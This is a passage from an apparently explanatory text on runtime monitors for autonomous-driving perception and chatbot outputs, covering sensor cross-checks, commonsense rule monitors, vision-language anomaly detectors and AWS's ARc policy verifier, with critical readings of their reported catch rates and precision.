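It is also hard to tell how well the 19% would hold up on a road. All the frames show the same test vehicle indoors, recorded by a stationary radar with a range of 25 metres. Each drive produced about 120 frames, so the test set contains roughly ten drives. The researchers also tuned the model's settings to this sensor. They expect the method to work less well when the radar sees only one side of the car, such as the front with no wheels showing, which is how an oncoming car appears just before a head-on collision.

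### Comparing boxes with camera images and lidar points

If a lidar detector locates a car in three dimensions, geometry determines where the car should appear in the camera image. *Weakly Supervised Monocular 3D Object Detection using Multi-View Projection and Direction Consistency* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A program projects the eight corners of the 3D box into the image and draws the smallest upright rectangle around them. This rectangle should match the camera detector's box. Kang and colleagues used such a check on their driving data. The match is never exact because cars are not cuboids, which makes the projected rectangle slightly too large, so the check needs a margin.

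Projection is much better at finding some errors than others. An object's height in the image is its real height divided by its distance, multiplied by a constant for the camera. With a constant of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 30 metres, 25 pixels high at 60 metres and 24 pixels high at 62 metres. A check with any reasonable margin would therefore accept a 2-metre error in the distance of a far-off car. It would also accept a 1.5-metre-tall car at 30 metres being reported as a 3-metre-tall car at 60 metres, because both are 50 pixels high. A limit on how tall a car can be would catch that mistake. *3D Bounding Box Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles by Cascaded Geometric Constraints* (2019) removes detections that break such limits or whose height in the image does not fit their distance.

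Like any extraction step, matching the two sets of boxes can go wrong. *Towards Consistent Object Detection via LiDAR-Camera Synergy* (2024) proposes starting the camera detector's search from the lidar boxes, so that every camera box belongs to a lidar box. This makes matching easier, but the camera detector is then no longer independent of the lidar, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the lidar was right.

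A checker can also skip the second detector's boxes and go to the raw lidar points. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, did this for MonoRUn, a network that estimates 3D boxes from camera images. Their checker runs in parallel with the network and covers only cars. It tests each box with four *energy functions*, which return zero for a perfect fit and larger values for worse ones:

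- *Shape* measures how far the lidar points inside the box lie from the surface of a typical car, which the checker derives from computer models of cars and adjusts to fit.
- *Silhouette* compares the outline of that fitted car with the outline that another network, Mask R-CNN, finds in the camera image.
- *Height* is the squared distance between the bottom of the box and the ground.
- *Tilt* measures whether the box stands upright on the ground, as it should if all four wheels touch the road.

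After the first fit, the checker runs a second one that puts much more weight on height and tilt, and tests whether the shape energy rises. For a real car, the energy should hardly change. When the network mistook a truck for a car, the lidar points did not fit any car shape and the energy was high.

The checker rejects a box if its energy exceeds 0.5. Applied to the unweighted height function alone, that threshold rejects a car floating more than 71 centimetres above the road. Applied to the tilt function, which is $(1-\cos\theta)^2$ for a tilt of $\theta$, it rejects only boxes that lean by more than 73 degrees. The threshold is therefore sensible for height but barely limits tilt. The researchers acknowledge that the energies are uncalibrated. They chose 0.5 using an artificial test set, which they made by randomly shifting boxes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, until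 half of them were wrong.

On KITTI, Vivekanandan and colleagues report much higher precision for the filtered boxes than for MonoRUn alone, but they show this only as curves. The checker also rejected some real cars because of lidar noise and motion during the scan. It probably rejects more real cars because it discards a box if Mask R-CNN found no object there, or if the box contains too few lidar points to test. "Cannot tell" would be a more accurate result for boxes with too few points. Checking a box takes 680 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 9 metres.

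### Plausibility scores for fused data

When several sensors cover the same road, a monitor can give each object a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Geissler and colleagues do this for roadside sensors that send a combined list of objects to automated vehicles. They use Dempster–Shafer theory to divide a total belief of 1 for each sensor among three possibilities: the object exists, it does not exist, or the sensor's data don't show which.

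Six factors determine the split. Belief moves towards "cannot tell" if the sensor is generally unreliable, if the object is outside the area it covers, or if another object should be hiding it. Belief moves towards "does not exist" if the sensor's tracker has low confidence in the object, if the object is off the road on a digital map, or if the object exceeds physical limits such as a length of 25 metres or a speed of 80 metres per second.

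For example, two sensors might each have a reliability of 0.9. Sensor A reports a car, but sensor B, which has a clear view of the same spot, reports nothing.

| | Exists | Does not exist | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sensor B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Combined | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

To combine them, the method multiplies the beliefs for each pair of possibilities, throws out the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The probability that the car exists is then about 48%, which is the belief in "exists" plus half the belief in "cannot tell". If a lorry blocks sensor B's view, B contributes nothing and the probability is 94%. The method therefore requires information about what each sensor should have been able to see.

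The combined row doesn't show how badly the sensors disagree. The contradictory pairs made up 80% of the total before the method discarded them, yet "cannot tell" ends up at only 0.05. Geissler and colleagues recover some of this information by counting disagreements over time. A sensor's *miss ratio* is the share of the objects it should have seen that it missed. Its *unexpected observation rate* is the share of its reports that lie outside its clear view.

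They planted three faults in simulations and averaged these figures over 5-second intervals. On a 600-metre section of highway with 12 radars, turning one radar by a few degrees raised its miss ratio and lowered its unexpected observation rate. Setting one radar's tracker to accept new objects too readily raised the miss ratios of neighbouring radars, which could not confirm the nonexistent cars it reported. At a city intersection with two lidars, a simulated mud splash on one raised the affected lidar's miss ratio. All three faults also lowered the probability of existence for nearby objects.

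The experiments show that these faults leave traces, but Geissler and colleagues do not report what share of them were caught, and they assume that only one sensor fails at a time. Even when only one fails, the miss ratio can point to the wrong sensor. If lidar 2 reports cars that lidar 1 does not, lidar 1 may be dirty or lidar 2 may be reporting cars that aren't there. With only two sensors, either fault raises lidar 1's miss ratio.

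### Finding the faulty module

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, worked out when disagreements between modules are enough to identify the faulty ones. They adapted a theory from the 1960s about computers whose processors test one another. Each module is a point in a graph, and each test that compares two modules is a line between them. The monitor searches for the smallest set of faulty modules that would explain which tests failed.

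Suppose a deer is standing on the road, and a monitor compares the objects reported by the lidar, camera and radar modules two modules at a time.

| Which modules miss the deer | Lidar–camera | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass | No fault |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass | Camera is faulty |
| Camera and lidar | pass | fail | fail | Radar is faulty |
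| All three | pass | pass | pass | No fault |

If only the camera misses the deer, both tests comparing it with the other modules fail, and the monitor correctly identifies the camera as faulty. If the lidar also misses the deer, the camera and lidar agree, so the monitor identifies the radar as faulty even though it was the only module that was right. If all three miss the deer, every test passes. With only two modules, a failed test would not show which one was wrong.

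Identifying $t$ faulty modules generally requires at least $2t+1$ modules, so three for one fault and five for two. It also requires enough tests. If five modules form a ring and each tests only the next, the tests are guaranteed to identify only one faulty module. The researchers' example, a system that works out a vehicle's position, has eleven modules but is also limited to one fault.

Adding tests between successive moments can raise the limit. For three of the eleven modules, which report 100 times a second, comparing three successive moments raised it from one fault to three. However, in the theory, a module counts separately at each moment, so one module that is wrong at all three moments counts as three faults and reaches the limit. The gain is therefore larger for brief faults than for persistent ones.

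The guarantees also depend on how reliable the tests are. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) applied the theory to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They ran three tests on each of the six pairs of its lidar, camera, radar and sensor-fusion modules, 18 tests in all. The tests check whether the two modules report the same number of obstacles, whether matched obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their classes agree. If every test fails whenever something it covers is wrong, the monitor can identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, the number drops to three. If a test may pass whatever faults are present, it drops to zero.

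Real tests can themselves be wrong, so the researchers also trained a monitor that learns how often each module and each test is wrong. In ten simulated scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, it identified 67% of the faults with a precision of 85%. Detecting whether anything was wrong was easier, and most methods caught more than 80% of cases with a precision above 90%. On this task, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct in 89% of the samples, compared with 77% for the trained monitor, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Precision would be lower on ordinary roads, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke errors.

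### Objects that have no box

Checks on reported boxes cannot find objects that the detector missed. Comparing a reported car with the radar echo, size limits or energy functions can show that it is implausible, but cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the network overlooked. A checker that deletes implausible boxes makes the problem worse, because every real car it deletes becomes a missed object. To find missed objects, a monitor needs evidence about the places where the detector reported nothing.

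A second sensor can detect an obstacle that the first one misses, as long as it covers the right spot. Antonante and colleagues simulated a deer crossing the road in front of a car running their trained monitor. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. Because the camera and lidar agreed, the tests passed and the alarm stopped. It resumed when the radar detected the deer again. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. The researchers suggest that the test should take earlier detections into account, since an obstacle that leaves a sensor's field of view has probably not vanished.

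The lidar's own detector in that example was a neural network, and it may have missed the deer because its training data included too few deer. A simpler program can find obstacles without recognising them. On flat ground, neighbouring lidar beams return from predictable distances, and anything that sticks up changes those distances. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses this geometry to look for obstacles below an air taxi, because safety certification requires a program that engineers can analyse completely, and they cannot yet do that with neural networks. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, derived strict bounds on the obstacles that such an algorithm can detect. Engineers can use these bounds to work out how good a lidar has to be to meet a given safety standard. The bounds are necessary because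 small obstacles can fit between the beams. If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap between them at 50 metres is 35 centimetres, enough to miss a small animal.

A monitor that detects everything sticking up from the road also raises false alarms. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor that turns lidar points into a map of occupied areas and compares it with the main detector's output. Points from the road surface would make drivable space look occupied, so the monitor has to filter them out first. If the filter removes too few points, the car brakes for an empty road, and if it removes too many, it deletes those that belong to a person lying on the ground. The approach also assumes that the lidar receives points from every relevant object that is not hidden.

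Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Rabiee and Biswas that compares plans for the car instead of detected objects. One plan comes from a pair of cameras and the other from a supervisory sensor, and an inconsistency between them reveals that the cameras have failed. If the cameras miss an object that doesn't affect what the car should do, the plans still agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

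### Reading the detector's internal activity

Extra sensors are expensive, so some researchers look for signs of a missed object inside the detector. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains a monitor on the internal activity of CenterPoint, a lidar detector. The monitor computes five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each of 384 channels in two of CenterPoint's early layers. A small second network takes these 1,920 numbers from each of four successive frames and estimates the probability that the detector has missed at least one object in the area up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

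Unlike the other monitors in this section, this one learned from labelled examples which patterns of activity tend to accompany a miss. It has no human-readable constraint such as "cars stand on the ground".

Yatbaz and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 918 (15%) contained a missed object. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that read only one frame. The detector's confidence predicted misses worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and the highest score among many objects is usually high. The table gives the false-alarm rate and resulting precision at four catch rates.

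| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Flagging every frame would give a precision of 15%. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor has to flag nearly four out of five frames, and its precision is then barely higher than 15%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, combined with other evidence. It needs no extra sensor, and the second network takes only 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

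*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to predict when a detector has missed a person. It aims to improve on internal signals because the foundation model can draw on knowledge that the detector lacks.

TRIM gives only one probability for the whole area ahead. It does not locate the missed object, and it cannot distinguish an object with no box from one whose box is more than 3 metres out of place. A car could slow down in response to an alarm, but it could not use the alarm to steer around the object.

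## Checks against common sense about objects and actions

A report that a wall is crossing the street can pass every physical check if the wall has a sensible size and stands on the ground. To catch the error, a monitor needs some knowledge of what walls are and what they can do. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) presents such a monitor for programs that describe scenes in words. Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), explains in more detail how it works.

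### From a sentence to a verdict

Given the description "a wall crossing the street", the monitor works as follows:

1. It tags each word as a noun, verb and so on, and picks out the actor ("a wall"), the action ("cross") and the object ("the street"). A phrase such as "in a storm" would go into a separate slot for context.
2. It looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database that stores everyday facts as links between words, such as "hamburger is a food". It follows these links to the nearest of a few primitive actions, which Gilpin took from the AI researcher Roger Schank's work in the 1970s. They include moving, propelling, grasping and ingesting. "Cross" leads to "move".
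3. It follows links from the actor in the same way, to a broad category such as person, animal, plant, vehicle, object or weather. A wall is an object.
4. It applies the rule for the primitive action. People, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, but an object moves only if something propels it.
5. It returns "unreasonable" and builds an explanation from the rule that failed. For a moving laptop, the explanation begins: "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own."

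Because the monitor records each step, an engineer can find out why a verdict was wrong. For example, the monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" because it inferred that a hamburger is an animal. ConceptNet had linked hamburger to food and food to animal, so the inference was valid but relied on a bad link.

### Tests that the designer wrote

Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions she wrote, 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable. It wrongly flagged 10 of the reasonable ones and accepted 8 of the unreasonable ones. She traced 14 of these 18 mistakes to ConceptNet and the other 4 to the parser.

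A version for vehicle actions got all 24 of its test cases right. The cases covered every combination of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three motions (go forward, turn or stop) and whether a pedestrian was present. Gilpin says the perfect score makes sense, since there are only so many rules and combinations. The score shows that she wrote the rules correctly for the situations she had in mind. A situation she did not think of, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light, would be missing from both the rules and the test, so it could not lower the score.

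She also asked 100 people to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). The average rating was 3.94. The ratings measure persuasiveness, and an explanation can persuade people of a wrong verdict.

Gilpin did not test the monitor on captions from a real captioning program. She notes that this would be harder because a wrong caption often describes an ordinary scene other than the one in the picture. For example, the monitor would accept "A woman crossing the street" even if the picture showed a man on a ladder. If most caption errors are like this, the monitor can't catch most of them, however good its rules are.

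Gilpin's thesis includes a test on 18,538 labelled objects from the nuScenes driving data. The labels were correct, so she inserted errors. She altered about half of the objects, either by swapping the label or by changing the size by up to two standard deviations. When a pedestrian was relabelled "traffic cone", for instance, the monitor flagged the cone as too tall. Reporting every alarm gave the right answer for 85.6% of objects. Adding a program that settled disagreements between monitors, and gave priority to large moving objects near the car, raised this to 93.5%.

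In that better version, false alarms made up 4.8% of all objects and missed errors 1.7%. Half of the objects had been altered, so the catch rate was about 97% and the false-alarm rate about 10%. If only 1% of labels were wrong, roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. Real errors may also be harder to catch than random ones, because a detector is more likely to confuse a van with a truck than a pedestrian with a cone. Gilpin looked for a trained nuScenes detector whose actual mistakes she could examine, but did not find one.

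### Checking that a person has arms and legs

Common sense about objects also includes knowing their parts. If a detector labels a box "person", we should be able to find a head or some limbs in it. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, by Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, presents a monitor based on this idea. The monitor needs only the camera image and the detector's boxes.

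The monitor cuts each box out of the image and reduces it to colourless edges, so that lighting matters less. A small network then scores the presence of ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. A second network classifies the object from these ten scores alone. If its answer differs from the detector's label, the monitor raises an alarm, and an engineer can read the scores to see which parts were missing. Removing colour helped in bad conditions. With artificial fog, the monitor's network classified 85% of people correctly, compared with 35% for a version that kept colour.

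The researchers tested it on two detectors, one running on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and the other on KITTI. In the KITTI rows below, a box counted as false may be badly placed around a real object rather than empty.

| Errors to catch | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent people, COCO | 4% | 20% |
| Nonexistent cars, COCO | 12% | 26% |
| False pedestrian boxes, KITTI | 1% | 83% |
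| False pedestrian boxes, KITTI, after extra training | 95% | 72% |
| False car boxes, KITTI | 7% | 96% |
| False car boxes, KITTI, after extra training | 56% | 81% |

The COCO figures are probably too low. Keser and colleagues examined more than 50 of the supposedly nonexistent objects that the monitor had let through, and found that most had been classed as nonexistent because of errors in the human labels.

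The jump from 1% to 95% came with extra training, for which the researchers marked the detector's boxes on half of the KITTI images as right or wrong. They trained the monitor on those boxes and tested it on the other half of the images. The monitor had learned how this detector goes wrong on these roads, perhaps from clues that have little to do with arms and legs. An engineer who replaces the detector may have to retrain the monitor. Without the extra training, the parts check would work with any detector, but it caught very little.

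Hidden body parts are another difficulty. A box around half a person may be misplaced, or it may be correct because a parked car hides the other half. A person pictured on a poster also passes the check, because the picture shows a head and arms. Like other checks on reported boxes, this one cannot find people whom the detector missed, as Keser notes in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (2023).

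### Rules need exceptions, and the exceptions never end

The rule that objects do not move by themselves needs exceptions, because a hurricane can blow a mailbox across a street. If the description includes "in a hurricane", Gilpin's monitor changes the primitive action from "move" to "propel", and the description passes the check. She entered the extreme conditions (hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods) by hand.

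That list does not cover a mailbox that two workers are carrying, or one that has fallen off a lorry and is sliding along the road. Someone could add both, but exceptions have exceptions too. A mailbox set in concrete, for example, may stay put in a hurricane. Nobody can write down every condition under which an everyday rule holds, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. Each added exception also makes some errors harder to detect. Once the monitor accepts moving mailboxes in storms, it cannot catch a captioning program that invents one in a storm, when cameras are likely to perform worst.

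Such rules can be written as defaults, which hold unless something in the scene cancels them. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) gives the example of a 35 speed limit sign misread as 85. By default, 85 is too high for a city, so the reading is suspect. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses defaults about how other drivers behave to correct a car's object detector. If several cars change lane at the same spot, the program infers an obstacle there, unless a nearby intersection explains the lane changes. Drivers also move over together where a lane ends or when an ambulance is behind them, so those cases need exceptions too. The exception for intersections also prevents the rule from finding obstacles near them.

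In a driving simulator, the obstacle rule was right in 100% of frames, but every frame contained an obstruction and every recording contained a group lane change, so a program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%. The traffic-light test is more informative. The program infers a red light from signs such as a stopped car in front or a stream of cross traffic. The rules were right in about 70% to 95% of the frames where they applied. Letting them overrule the detector improved accuracy in all eight recordings, from 26% to 81% in one but only from 35% to 41% in another.

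An output can break a commonsense rule for three reasons, and each calls for a different response. The table applies Gilpin's rule about moving objects.

| What has gone wrong | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | The program described a passing lorry as a wall | Distrust the description and check another sensor |
| The world is unusual | A storm is blowing a tree across the road | Believe the output and slow down |
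| The rule is incomplete | A ball is rolling across the road | Believe the output and repair the rule later |

The rule alone gives the same result in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a lidar measurement of the same spot. The worst mistake is to treat an unusual world as a wrong output. The tilt check in the previous section would make this mistake with a car lying on its side. The car leans by 90 degrees, so the checker would discard its box, and with it the report of a serious obstacle. The boundary between an unusual world and an incomplete rule depends partly on what the designer includes in the rule. If the designer adds storms, the tree no longer triggers an alarm.

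### Asking a model whether a scene makes sense

Designers can use language models instead of writing the exceptions by hand, because the models' training text already includes trees in storms and balls in streets. Vera, a 2023 model, scored the plausibility of short English statements. More recent work uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to assess whole scenes. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives a prompt for using GPT-4o as a car's fault monitor. For each object, the model has to answer whether it is a common sight while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

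A lorry carrying traffic lights is a good test because the lorry and the lights are both real, and a self-driving car might obey the lights even if its detector has labelled everything correctly. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 100 real driving images, half of which showed something out of place. When asked only whether a scene was anomalous, GPT-5 caught 77% of the anomalies with a precision of 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% with a precision of 94%. Newer models would probably do better.

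The researchers then split the question into parts with a system called SAVANT. It first has the model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light separately. It then gives the model these descriptions along with the image and asks for a verdict. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the catch rate rose from 62% to 90%, and precision rose slightly. The extra questions helped small models much less, and the smallest one became less accurate.

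SAVANT took about 18 seconds per image, so the researchers trained a small open model to give the verdict directly. It took 0.08 seconds per image and caught 91% of the anomalies with a precision of 97%. These results call for caution, partly because Gemini drafted the labels for both training and testing. People reviewed and corrected the labels, but some of Gemini's judgements probably survived. The test set was also half anomalies. If one image in a hundred were anomalous, the same model's precision would be about 25%.

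Results on video are weaker. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran a small vision-language model on practice clips for the British hazard perception test. The model took about half a second per clip segment and flagged 51 of 66 hazards, but it also flagged 84 of 180 normal segments, so only 38% of its flags were correct (its precision). The researchers' targets are to catch at least 90% of hazards with a precision of at least 80%. They count the precision target as met because the model reached 83% on photographs of roads, but 79% of those photographs showed damage, so flagging every one would have given a precision of 79%.

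They also found that compressing the model can make it miss most hazards even as its accuracy rises. One version, which stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits, flagged only 7 of the 66 hazards. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because most segments were normal and it passed nearly all of them. On the photographs, the same compression had done slightly better than a milder one, so a test on still images would not have revealed the problem.

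### Comparing the scene with what the car did

A monitor can flag a strange scene, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights, without checking whether the car responds correctly, in this case by ignoring the lights. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that checks the car's action. A vision-language model takes a short video clip that ends before the car's decisive reaction and outputs whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this answer with how the car moved. It raises an alarm if, for example, the answer is to continue past a stop sign on a billboard but the car brakes to a halt.

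On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 correct ones. Asking the same model to judge the whole video in one step caught only 59 wrong actions, with 9 false alarms. When people marked the moment of decision in each clip, the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose in use, which are more dangerous. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 650 metres. For now it is too slow to intervene during a drive and can only review one afterwards.

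### Wider coverage, weaker audit trail

A system like Gilpin's would need separate rules for fire hoses, murals and traffic lights on lorries, whereas a vision-language model can at least attempt all three cases. None of these studies ran a rule-based monitor on the same scenes, so there is no figure for how much coverage improves.

Mistakes are harder to correct in a monitor that uses a language model than in one that uses a knowledge base. Gilpin could trace each of her monitor's 18 mistakes to the parser or to ConceptNet, and anyone can delete ConceptNet's link from food to animal or update an outdated fact. A language model has no such entry to correct, so engineers mostly change the prompt and measure again. The model may also share the errors of the system it monitors. Adejumo and colleagues tried more than 30 wordings of an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures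 of hazards. In the one-step version, the wording they chose raised accuracy from 62% to 75%, but they measured this on the same clips they had used to choose it.

A model can give reasons for its verdict, but these are not a record of how it reached the verdict. Brusnicki and colleagues had to filter out training examples in which the model's verdict contradicted its explanation. Their most accurate version outputs only a two-token verdict, without an explanation.

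Adejumo and colleagues' design keeps part of the audit trail, because the model must state an expected action before the comparison. When the expected action was acceptable, the comparison was right in 180 of 181 clips, so nearly all the other mistakes must come from the model's interpretation of the scene or the measurement of the car's motion. In the variant with marked decision times, 21 of the 42 errors came from one group of clips showing a mural. An engineer can use these results to see which scenes the model misinterprets, but has no rule to fix.

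## Checks of a language model's answers against written rules

The vision-language models in the previous section had to judge for themselves what makes sense on a road, but an airline's chatbot has to follow a written refund policy. A monitor can use a language model to translate the policy and the chatbot's answer into formulas, then use an ordinary program to check whether the answer follows from the policy.

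Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a monitor of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run chatbots in regulated fields such as finance and health care. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses keep to a company's rules. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the engineers who built the monitor (An, Bayless and colleagues) call it ARc, explain how it works and measure how often it is right.

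### From a policy to formulas

ARc translates the policy once, before the chatbot goes into service. It splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. For a park's admission policy, one variable records whether it is low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 0.75 times the normal fee. ARc then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing but come from different passages. It produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

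People can then review the rules, which matters because a policy may state an exception many pages after the rule it modifies. Ryanair's policy, for example, begins by refusing refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later, it grants refunds to passengers whom the airline did not allow to board. ARc turned both statements into strict rules, so a passenger kept off a flight that operated was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. When a test question came from such a passenger, ARc reported a contradiction and listed the two rules, which showed the reviewers what to fix.

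The company has to decide how to fill some gaps in its rules. The same policy offers refunds for delays of five hours or more, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

Each time the chatbot answers a question, ARc translates the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that the park allows entry.

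### What the solver does

A solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and looks for values of the variables that make all of them true at once. It finds such values, proves that none exist, or gives up.

ARc tests whether a conclusion follows by giving the solver the policy, the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values make all three true, the conclusion follows, because it cannot be false when the policy and premises are true. In the table, $M$ stands for the policy's rules, $P$ for the premises and $C$ for the conclusion. The symbol $\models$ means that whatever is on its right is true whenever everything on its left is true.

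| Verdict | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | $M \wedge P \models \neg C$ | The conclusion must be false |
| Valid | $M \wedge P \models C$ | The conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | neither $C$ nor $\neg C$ follows | The conclusion may be true or false |

ARc checks for "impossible" first because anything follows from a contradiction. Without that step, an answer with contradictory premises would count as both valid and invalid. ARc can also report that a text is too complex, that it could not translate the text into the policy's variables, or that its translations disagree.

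### The park ticket

An and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60 each in packs of five, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's expense.

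A visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers that it is not.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash payment | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

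Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the visitor can get in and has 6 cents left. No other number of credits works, because 10 would bring the total to $37.54 and 20 would exceed half the fee.

The solver finds one case in which the visitor can enter and one in which the visitor cannot, so "not enough" does not follow from the policy and the verdict is "satisfiable". ARc returns both cases as feedback. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the same answer, both called it valid. They reasoned that credits could not help because credits reduce the discount, but neither model worked out the total.

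Even here, the verdict depends on how ARc translated the English. "Can I visit the park?" would normally mean "is there any way for me to pay?", which would make the chatbot's "no" wrong. ARc instead treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, so "no" is true for some visitors and false for others. The tax rule is also ambiguous. If the tax applied to the $38.125 fee instead of the visitor's expense, the total with credits would be $35.94, and "not enough" would be correct.

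### The benchmark in both counts

An and colleagues tested ARc on questions about policy documents from ConditionalQA, a public collection. They used 377 valid answers and 186 invalid ones, most of which they made by altering valid answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They ran each answer through ARc three times, using translated policies that nobody had vetted, and got 1,689 verdicts.

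| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were not valid | 10 | 548 |

The main result is a *soundness* of 99.4%, which is the share of all verdicts that were not wrong approvals (10 of 1,689 were). Recall, the share of valid answers that ARc approved, was 14.9%. An and colleagues count approvals as positives, so their "false positive" is a missed error. If every verdict other than "valid" is counted as an alarm, ARc raised an alarm on about 98% of the answers that were not valid and about 85% of the valid ones.

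An approval from ARc is therefore good evidence that an answer is valid, since 94% of approved answers were. An alarm is very weak evidence that an answer is not valid, because only 36% of the answers that raised alarms were not valid, compared with 33% of all answers in the test.

Soundness is a generous measure because a monitor that approves nothing scores 100%. It also depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, a monitor that approves everything scores 99%, the target An and colleagues set. They acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

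They also ran other methods on the same answers, several of them based on judge models. SelfCheckGPT checks whether several generated answers disagree. LINC, which also translates text into logic, could not produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

| Method | Not-valid answers stopped | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.8% | 6.6% |
| ARc, all three translations must agree | 98.2% | 14.9% |
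| ARc, one translation | 95.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judge-model votes, all must agree | 94.6% | 32.4% |
| One judge model with extended thinking | 91.2% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 86.3% |

If a chatbot gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, ARc would approve about 134 correct answers and 2 wrong ones at these rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge model with extended thinking, would approve 495 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. A similar share of their approvals would be wrong, 1.3% for ARc and 1.7% for the judge. ARc lets through fewer wrong answers mainly because it approves far fewer answers overall.

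Which monitor is better depends on what the company does with answers the monitor does not approve. ARc would leave 864 answers for revision or for a person to check, and the judge would leave 496. ARc may still be worth using if one wrong promise about a loan is very expensive, but if the company has to pay staff to answer six questions out of seven, it has automated little of the work.

The ten wrong approvals are also a small sample. Because each answer went through ARc three times, they could come from as few as four different answers.

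### Agreement, vetting and feedback

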